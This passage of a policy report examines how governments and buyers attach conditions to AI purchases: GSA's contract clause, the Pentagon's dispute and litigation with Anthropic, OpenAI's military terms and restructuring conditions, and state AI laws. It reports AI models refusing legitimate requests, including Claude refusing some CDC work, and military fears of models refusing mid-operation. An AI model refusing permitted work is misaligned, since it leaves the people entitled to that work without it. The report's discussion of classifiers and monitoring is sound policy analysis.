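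Companies objected strongly. In the June version, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA limited the clause to large language models that process government data and replaced the ban on foreign models with a duty to "maximize" the use of American ones. It also capped what a contractor would owe for removing a failed system, and promised written notice and a chance to fix problems before ending a contract for cause.

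GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the current version on 28 September. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares it with the June draft, and FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes several of its terms.

| | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, with exceptions for incidental use | Systems in which a language model is a "material feature" and handles government data directly |
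| Foreign technology | Banned | Contractor must maximize American models | Contractor must maximize American systems |
| Suppliers behind the contractor | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Political bias | Commercial efforts to follow "unbiased AI principles" | Detailed mandatory principles | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
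| Security incidents to report within 72 hours | Any confirmed or suspected incident | Any incident affecting a company that handles government data | Incidents affecting the model that may affect government data |
| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

GSA's September version narrowed what the clause covers and what companies must report, but it strengthened the agency's right to stop using a model. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the stronger right in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* because AI tools often behave in unexpected ways.

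Several terms in the GSA clause resemble the hospital coalition's sample contract terms on incident reports and update checks. A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). It must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it. If the system works through intermediate steps, such as searching documents or carrying out tasks, the contractor must give the government a summary of the recorded steps.

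Almost all of the clause concerns data, ownership and performance, and it sets no conditions on catastrophic risk. The nine-page March draft didn't require a test of whether the model can help with biological weapons, protection of the developer's model weights against theft, or a promise to withhold a dangerous model. Mondaq, FedScoop and Legal 500 don't describe any of these requirements in the September clause either.

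Two terms come closer to making a purchase depend on safety. The contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that reduces a model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". The government may also run its own automated tests for safety, among other things, and can suspend the model afterwards without needing a reason. An official could use these terms to check whether a new version has become easier to misuse. But the clause doesn't require that test or specify what result would stop the purchase.

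The narrower reporting duty may also matter for serious risks. If thieves stole a model's weights without touching any government data, the June wording might have required the developer to report the theft, since it covered any incident affecting a company that handled such data. The September wording probably wouldn't, because the theft wouldn't threaten the government's own information.

Some of the remaining terms are too vague to enforce consistently. The government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", but Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that she didn't know exactly what that meant. A contractor can't tell in advance whether it complies with a term like this, and an official who dislikes a supplier could use the term as a pretext.

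### What changed on 19 October

The clause became mandatory on 19 October 2026 for new GSA solicitations within its scope. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contracting officers may also add it to earlier solicitations and existing contracts. GSA issued the clause as a deviation, so it already applies, and formal rulemaking with another round of public comment will follow.

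A new bidder has to accept the clause as part of the deal, but GSA has less leverage over companies that already hold contracts. Under the rules in Koses's memo, an officer can add a new term to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the contractor something of value in return. The hospital in the earlier example would also have to offer something in return if it asked for a commitment after signing.

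GSA can avoid part of this problem because many companies sell through its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalogue that lists Claude and ChatGPT, and it updates those contracts in bulk. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026), written while GSA was still considering the March draft, explained that contractors would have 60 days to accept the change. A company that refused could keep its current contract for a while, but GSA could decline to extend it, and GSA officers rarely grant exceptions.

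Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) says that GSA plans to add the September clause to the Schedule through an update called Refresh 34. The article appeared on 17 November, less than a month after the clause took effect, so it was too early to tell whether any developer had changed a model because of the clause.

### How duties reach the model supplier

Like hospitals, government departments often buy a model without dealing with its developer. Suppose a department buys a document-search tool from a contractor, and the tool runs on another company's model. The contractor signs the safety clause, but only the developer can say whether a new version of the model has weaker guardrails.

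The contractor can deal with this by putting the same duties into its agreement with the developer, which procurement lawyers call "flowing down" the terms. Sometimes the government requires this, as in the Department of Energy's clause on unbiased AI, which applies to subcontractors at every level. Even without a requirement, Tillipman expects contractors to write duties such as incident reporting and cooperation with audits into their supply agreements, because the contractors will be held responsible for the developer's failures. A developer could then be subject to federal conditions without signing a federal contract.

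However, the penalty may fall on the contractor when the developer is at fault. Suppose the search tool earns the contractor $4 million and the contractor pays the developer $100,000 for the model. If the developer refuses to give notice of weakened guardrails, the contractor may lose $4 million, but it can threaten the developer with the loss of only $100,000. The National Law Review article warned that, under the March draft, a contractor could be liable for a provider it had no realistic means of controlling. The contractor could switch to a more cooperative developer, stop selling to the government, or sign the contract and hope the developer complies.

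Suppliers also objected to duties that had little to do with their work. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the June draft's flow-down terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These developers may not know who is using their models and so may be unable to report on that use. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

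GSA largely accepted this. Under the September clause, subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or run the AI system take on duties only to the extent that they handle government data. That limit makes sense for a clause about data, but it makes the clause a poor way to regulate developers. If the contractor runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer never sees the government's data and probably has no duties under the clause. The same may be true of a developer whose model runs on a cloud company's servers, depending on who can access the data. A future clause about dangerous capabilities would need a different trigger, because those risks come from how the developer built the model, regardless of whose data it processes.

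### When a false assurance becomes fraud

A company that breaks a contract with the government usually loses the contract or pays some damages, but lying about the breach can cost it much more. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Private whistleblowers can bring the case and keep a share of the recovery, so the government doesn't have to discover the lie on its own.

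In the search-tool example, the contractor might certify that none of its suppliers trains models on government data and then send an invoice. If a supplier has been training on the data, the certificate is false, but the contractor is liable only if it knew that, deliberately avoided finding out, or showed reckless disregard for the truth. It therefore has good reason to ask the developer for written assurances. The developer takes on risk by giving them, because the Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes another company to submit a false claim.

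The false statement must also be material, meaning it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay. The Department of Energy tried to settle this in advance by describing compliance with its AI principles as "material" to award and payment, but the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such labels don't decide the question. If the government regularly pays contractors it knows are breaking a rule, that is strong evidence that the rule isn't material. An agency that waives a safety term whenever it becomes inconvenient may therefore lose the ability to punish companies that lie about complying with it.

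GSA's acquisition rules forbid it from requiring new certifications, such as a safety certificate from every bidder, unless a federal statute on the subject allows them. A contractor can still be liable without a certification, since *Escobar* also allows claims over invoices that mislead by omission. But a precise written statement is easier to prove false. A prosecutor can check a statement like "We tested this model for help with cyberattacks on 3 May, and here is the result", but would find almost nothing to check in "we take safety seriously".

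In the simple model, the Act raises both the penalty for a breach and the chance that someone reports it, but only for promises that the government has put into a contract. It does not cover a developer that breaks a public pledge about dangerous capabilities, because the developer has made no claim for payment that depended on the pledge.

### State governments and private buyers

State governments have the same power over their purchases but seem to have made less use of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) examined AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. About 77 per cent of the provisions were boilerplate, while 5.3 per cent covered transparency, 3.0 per cent cybersecurity, and 2.4 per cent fairness and accountability. Some of the contracts last a decade or more, so a state that omits a requirement at the start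 may have to wait years to add it.

States often share contracts. One state runs the competition and negotiates the terms, and others can then buy on those terms without repeating the process. This could give a small state safeguards that it couldn't have negotiated alone, but it can also commit many governments to the same bad contract. One of the Federation's proposals is that states require a vendor fact sheet about each AI system before they award or renew a contract.

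Private buyers can add terms faster because they don't need a rulemaking or an open competition. The hospital coalition's sample contract shows how much a private customer can ask for, but it is a template, so it doesn't show that a developer agreed to those terms or changed its practices as a result.

Private demands are also hard to study because companies usually keep their contracts confidential. A bank might persuade a developer to add a safeguard and never tell anyone, or a developer might accept a strict-looking term that describes what it was already doing. To tell these cases apart, an outsider would need to see the signed contract and know how the developer behaved before signing.

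Federal terms may help private buyers get similar commitments. A contractor that has negotiated incident reports from a developer for its government customers has less reason to refuse them to a hospital. A hospital may also be able to ask for documents that the developer has already prepared for GSA and could share with little effort.

### Insurers and cloud providers

An insurer can refuse to cover an AI system or charge more for a risky one. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A hospital with such an exclusion would have to bear some losses itself or persuade the developer to cover them, so it would have more reason to want a safe model. But the exclusion sets no safety requirements for the developer, who can't restore the hospital's cover by passing a test.

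Insurance that depends on an audit is closer to a precondition. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, insures AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and ties the insurance to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Companies that want this insurance often build their agents on another developer's model. An audit can make such a company restrict what its agent may do, but it has less influence over how the developer trained the model.

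Insurance also gives weak incentives to prevent the worst accidents. An insurer whose policy has a $50 million limit pays $50 million whether the harm comes to $50 million or $50 billion, so it gains nothing from a safeguard that would reduce the harm from $50 billion to $50 million.

Cloud companies have more direct influence because they can decline to offer a model on their platforms. Developers have depended on them to reach federal customers, as the wait for FedRAMP accreditation showed. The September clause preserves some of that dependence by generally keeping government data on agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorized services.

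However, a cloud company has little reason to be strict. It earns money when customers use the model, and a developer it turns away can go to a competitor. Some cloud companies also invest in the developers: Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A cloud company that refused to sell its partner's latest model over a safety concern would lose revenue and reduce the value of its investment. Cloud companies are more likely to insist on protections against harms they would have to pay for, such as a breach of their own servers.

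### Joint demands and antitrust law

Buyers can get more from a developer by acting together, but American antitrust law limits how they do it. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Hospitals in the same city compete with one another, so an agreement among them to refuse to buy from a supplier could count as a group boycott. Courts condemn some boycotts without asking whether they harmed competition in the particular case.

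Courts usually treat joint buying less harshly. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of an office-supply retailer as automatically illegal, because such cooperatives can lower costs. The automatic rule might apply if the cooperative had market power or controlled something a firm needed to compete. A few small hospitals that jointly refuse an AI product therefore face less legal risk than a group that includes most of the country's hospitals, although the larger group would have much more influence on the developer.

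A safety purpose is not a complete defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. A court would probably be more sympathetic to a safety standard for AI models, since it isn't a ban on price competition, but calling an agreement a safety measure wouldn't be enough to protect the hospitals that made it.

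An industry body can reduce the risk by publishing a standard that sets out what a safe supplier should do, bases its requirements on evidence, and lets any developer qualify. Each hospital then decides for itself whether to buy from a supplier that falls short, so hospitals that make the same choice haven't agreed to a boycott.

The process for writing the standard still has to be fair. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), manufacturers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturers weren't immune from antitrust liability. An AI developer that helped write a hospital standard and steered it against a competitor's product could face a similar claim. Hospitals can take advice from developers but should keep them from controlling the vote.

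A published standard that every hospital is free to ignore is legally safer, but it gives hospitals less bargaining power because it doesn't penalize those that buy separately. The three hospitals in the earlier example needed such a penalty, but adding one would make the arrangement look much more like a boycott. Hospitals can still share their safety test results, which carries less legal risk as long as they don't also exchange prices or buying plans. A government department that sets conditions for its own purchases avoids the problem because it makes no agreement with a competitor.

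## What happens when the customer wants fewer safeguards?

A government department can also use its buying power to ask for fewer safeguards. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to lift its last two limits on how the military could use Claude. When Anthropic refused, the department tried to stop its contractors from doing any business with the company.

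### How the dispute began

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had passed 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Palantir, a defence contractor, also supplied Claude on classified networks as part of its own software.

Much of the history comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of the two lawsuits that followed. Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules to let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

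In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers hadn't written surveillance law with AI in mind. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

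In a memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026). He also told them to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Like the hospital board's rule in the bargaining example, the memo made it harder for the Pentagon's negotiators to give way. Anthropic had meanwhile defended its limits in public, so both sides now ran the risk of ending up with no deal, which Schelling had warned about.

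Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national defence needs. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

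On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. On 4 March the department formally notified Anthropic that it was a supply chain risk under two statutes. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary running the negotiations, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

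### Two ways to write a prohibition

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's statement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits as Anthropic and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer, and said that Anthropic shouldn't be designated a risk. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that Jeremy Lewin, a senior administration official, claimed Anthropic had already rejected the compromise that OpenAI and xAI accepted.

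The limits sound alike, but the contract terms differ.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
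| Who interprets the limit | Anthropic wanted to enforce its own limits | The government, at least at first |
| Technical control once the model is in use | None | Cloud-only access, with filters that OpenAI runs |

Tillipman thinks the main difference is who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses whether or not the law allowed them. OpenAI's agreement permits all lawful purposes and describes its limits by referring to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon interprets when it decides what to do.

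The published weapons term doesn't forbid OpenAI's model from directing a weapon that department policy lets fire without a person's approval. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so the department couldn't loosen the limit by rewriting its policy. The published text dates the department's directive on autonomous weapons to January 2023, but it gives no date for the "Department policy" that determines when the model may direct one. Tillipman points out that the public would need to see the whole agreement to tell how this freeze on policy would work.

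OpenAI added the surveillance term on 2 March, after a user boycott and an open letter in which hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees backed Anthropic's position. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company had rushed the deal. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".

The word "intentionally" narrows this promise considerably. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map the contacts of a suspect overseas, and the answer includes a detailed profile of the suspect's cousin in Ohio. The analyst didn't set out to watch an American, so the department could say it kept its promise. A stricter clause would define surveillance to include results like this, or at least require someone to log and review them.

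The sentence opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which can be read in two ways. A hospital's supplier might promise that, "consistent with applicable privacy law, it will not sell patient records". This could mean that the supplier won't sell them, as the law already requires, or only that it won't sell them when the law forbids it. The second reading gives the hospital nothing it didn't already have. Tillipman thinks the structure of OpenAI's agreement favours that reading, which would not address Anthropic's worry about surveillance, because the company thought the law itself was out of date.

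Other parts of the amendment are stronger. It specifically covers the deliberate tracking of Americans with personal data the government has bought, instead of just citing statutes. The department also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. That limit is probably the easiest to check, because it depends on who is using the model, not why.

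Anthropic's outright bans would have needed interpretation too. Someone has to decide when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, or whether a drone is fully autonomous if a person approves the area it searches but not each target. If the supplier decides, the customer may not know which uses are allowed until the supplier objects to one.

### What cloud access and classifiers add

OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as the contract. The department reaches its models through the cloud, and OpenAI doesn't install them on "edge devices", such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. OpenAI also runs classifiers, programs that look for prohibited uses, and can update them as it learns more. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government on the deployment.

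Anthropic had nothing comparable on Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security users. It couldn't see the department's prompts or shut the model down. A monitoring tool recorded risk scores, but Anthropic had no access to them. In the simple model of commitment, Anthropic's chance of discovering a breach was therefore low unless somebody told it. OpenAI's design should make discovery more likely, and might stop a prohibited use before harm occurs.

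It's hard to know how well these controls work. Keeping the model in the cloud doesn't rule out every autonomous use, because a weapon with a good connection might take instructions from a model on a distant server. A classifier may also be unreliable when the same request is legitimate for one purpose and prohibited for another. For example, a request to summarise someone's movements may not show whether the person is a foreign agent or a protester in Chicago.

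Tillipman also thinks the agreement leaves unresolved whether OpenAI's control over its safeguards or the department's right to any lawful use prevails when a classifier blocks something lawful. Hegseth's memo suggests that the department would expect to prevail. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted. OpenAI's safeguards may therefore last only as long as its models are better than those of a more compliant rival.

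### Why the government isn't an ordinary customer

Even a well-drafted limit is harder to enforce against the federal government than against a hospital. Under most federal contracts, the government can order changes to the work or end the deal whenever it chooses ("termination for convenience"). A contractor that thinks the government has broken the terms usually has to keep working while it pursues a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. If it wins, it normally gets money, perhaps years later, which does little to help anyone the government has already watched.

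Anthropic's $200 million deal was an "other transaction", a flexible agreement outside the main federal purchasing rules. The Contract Disputes Act doesn't cover these agreements, so each side has only the remedies it negotiated. Press reports suggest the newer deals take the same form, but OpenAI hasn't said what kind of contract it signed.

OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms, but by then the prohibited use would already have happened, and the government might not let a supplier leave. The Washington Post reported that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until they had a replacement. In his February order, Hegseth called Anthropic a national security risk but also told it to keep supplying the military for up to six months.

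GSA had the same idea as the Pentagon. In its March draft clause for civilian agencies, it proposed barring AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's own discretionary policies.

### The case for the Pentagon

An army can't easily depend on a supplier whose model may refuse a request in the middle of a battle. Suppose an officer is using the model to sort reports of incoming missiles, and it refuses because the request resembles a prohibited use. The officer can't wait for a software update and has no time to learn another system. A delay that a civilian customer could usually tolerate might get people killed.

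The model could refuse even if its developer wanted to help. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and nobody at the agency seems to have suspected malice. But refusals like these give a government some reason to worry that a model might also refuse requests during a war.

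Negotiating exceptions wouldn't solve this. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander under attack can't stop to call a software company, and may reasonably refuse to buy software that might require it.

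There is also a democratic argument for leaving these decisions to the government, since voters can remove a president who uses weapons badly but can't remove the head of a private company. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and deciding that a weapon has become too autonomous for a particular mission looks a lot like a military decision.

Michael also said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Many of the department's suppliers develop weapons, he argued, so a tool they can't use for their main job is a risk to the supply chain.

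These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else, but weaker reasons for what it did. Michael's original memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court, the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do this to a model already in use. It argued instead that a new version might contain hidden changes. The department tests each version before approving it, although no test is likely to catch everything. OpenAI, which the Pentagon chose instead, appears to have kept more technical power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had.

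The memo also treated Anthropic's criticism in the press as part of the risk. A customer may sensibly avoid a supplier it doesn't trust, and as Lawfare, a legal affairs site, noted, the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to drop a vendor. But Hegseth also told every military contractor to avoid Anthropic.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two statutes, which send challenges to different courts. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August.

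The statute in her case, Section 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit this definition. She also held that the statute didn't allow Hegseth to ban contractors from unrelated business with the company, and that the department had skipped required steps. Nothing in the record showed which milder measures it had considered. On the constitutional claims, she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and hadn't first given the company a chance to respond.

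The government argued that it would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin didn't accept this, because the department had worked under the same limits for two years without calling them a security risk. She also pointed to Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which implied that Claude was essential, and to Michael's friendly email after the designation. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

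The other case, brought under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

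The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-restricted models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. It also rejected the claim that he had retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The two courts applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about his motives.

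According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority rejected Anthropic's argument that the Act required a finding of malice. The judges found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, supply updates that changed its behaviour. They also cited earlier refusals, even though Anthropic had since resolved them. Much the same reasoning would apply to any developer that trains its own models.

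Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk, which she evidently thought didn't cover Anthropic. In May she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", according to *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse,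 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court doesn't appear to have decided by 3 December.

Several groups of former officials, including former service secretaries, filed briefs supporting Anthropic before the September ruling. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, a fear that could discourage safeguards. Anthropic got its security clearance while its two limits were in force, but those limits later became part of the case against it. A developer writing its first military contract might now leave such limits out, or tie them to existing law, as OpenAI did.

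### Where the leverage lay

The $200 million agreement gave the Pentagon very little leverage. Spread over two years, it was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, Anthropic's total revenue must have been higher still, and the contract was less than 5 per cent of that total.

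Anthropic estimated that the designation and the bans could cost it billions of dollars, at least 20 times what the contract was worth in a year. That estimate covers wider bans that Lin later struck down, so it overstates what the company stands to lose from the designation that remains. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about dealing with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

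In the simple model, a developer that turns down a deal gets nothing. Here the Pentagon made refusal cost far more than the lost contract. Suppose dropping the two limits would have cost Anthropic the equivalent of $500 million, counting lost trust among its staff and customers and the harm it expected to result. It wouldn't drop them to keep a $200 million contract, but it would to avoid losing $2 billion, unless it thought the threat was empty or expected a court to block it.

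Anthropic still refused. It may have valued the limits more than what it stood to lose, and it may have expected to win in court, as it partly did within a month. Refusing also had some commercial benefits, since the boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. The continuing designation didn't keep investors away. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, its shares closed that day at $97.17, above the offer price of $83.

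The Pentagon could do without Anthropic eventually, but not immediately. Its threat to drop the company was credible because OpenAI and xAI were willing to sell to the Pentagon. However, the military was using Claude in the Iran war and needed months to replace it.

If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a future defence secretary might use the same power to demand more safeguards. The label "supply chain risk" seems to fit a model that helps thieves break into military networks at least as well as it fits one that refuses an order. Developers would then have to satisfy the current secretary's view of safety, and might have to reverse a safeguard after the next election.

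## Can regulators make approval depend on safety commitments?

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to reorganise its for-profit business so that investors could hold ordinary shares in it. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, and both made safety commitments a condition. This is the closest real case of approval that depended on such commitments, because neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model.

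### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and either attorney general could have delayed the reorganisation for months by going to court. OpenAI couldn't easily wait, because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had agreed to invest up to $40 billion but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't finished reorganising by the end of the year.

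OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The company changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, pressed it to, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under the new plan, the nonprofit would control a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. Jennings reviewed the proposal for over a year before announcing her conditions. The California Department of Justice (2025) set out its own conditions in a signed memorandum with OpenAI.

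| | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|
| Safety committee | Belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release | Same, with a contract that gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions |
| Directors' duties | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | Same |
| Notice of changes | Advance notice of significant changes in governance | 21 days' notice of a change of control, mission or the nonprofit's rights, and advance notice of changes to the committee's authority |
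| Regular contact | None announced | Quarterly meetings with senior company staff and twice-yearly meetings with nonprofit directors |
| Disputes | No procedure announced | San Francisco Superior Court |

The committee can stop a model even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit its release. This is stronger than most frontier safety frameworks, because the committee can act on a danger nobody foresaw when the company wrote its thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. A director who thinks a release is dangerous but profitable must ignore the profit under the rule on directors' duties.

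However, the states don't approve models; a committee within OpenAI does. Bonta is entitled to be notified if the committee's authority changes, but not each time it approves a model. In a report by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had campaigned against the plan, counts 20 concessions. It calls the outcome substantially better than the original proposal, but still contrary to the charity's mission.

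Bonta also used some of his bargaining power on things other than safety. The first promise in the California memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the company must give 21 days' notice before moving them. The memorandum sets no minimum notice period for changes to the safety committee's authority.

### What each office can do after a breach

The California memorandum sets no fine. If OpenAI weakened the committee, Bonta could ask the San Francisco court to order the company to restore the committee's powers. The memorandum also makes his agreement not to object depend on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, so he could argue that he had relied on information that turned out to be false. He expressly kept all his other legal rights.

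The memorandum gives Bonta a better chance to act before OpenAI makes some changes. The 21-day period doesn't start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine them. The memorandum doesn't give him a veto, but his office has time to go to court before the company completes a change. OpenAI also can't end the agreement without the state's written consent, whereas a company can usually revise its safety framework by itself.

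Jennings announced no penalties or dispute procedure either. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", so she could probably sue if the nonprofit's directors neglected its mission.

Both offices lost leverage once the reorganisation took effect. Before that, they could delay a deal worth billions by withholding a letter. Now they would have to persuade a judge that OpenAI had broken its commitments, and a judge would be reluctant to unwind the reorganisation after investors had put money into the new company. A hospital similarly loses leverage if it waits until after installing a model to ask for incident reports.

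### Approving a model or policing a policy

If a model needs approval, its developer has to convince the regulator that it is safe enough before releasing it. Most AI laws instead require a developer to publish a safety policy and follow it. The developer decides when the model is ready, and the regulator has to notice and prove any breach afterwards. An understaffed regulator therefore delays releases when approval is required and misses violations when it isn't.

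California chose the second approach in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53. Earlier proposals included outside audits and a "kill switch" for some systems, according to the law firm Steptoe, but the final law left both out. Anthropic supported the bill, but the California State Assembly lists several trade associations that opposed it or wanted it amended, even though it had no approval requirement.

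New York's legislature initially went further than California's. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act much closer to California's law.

The European Union's AI Act requires more work before release. A developer must test a powerful model and reduce serious risks, whatever its own policy says. But it can release the model without approval from the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models.

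| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same thresholds | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
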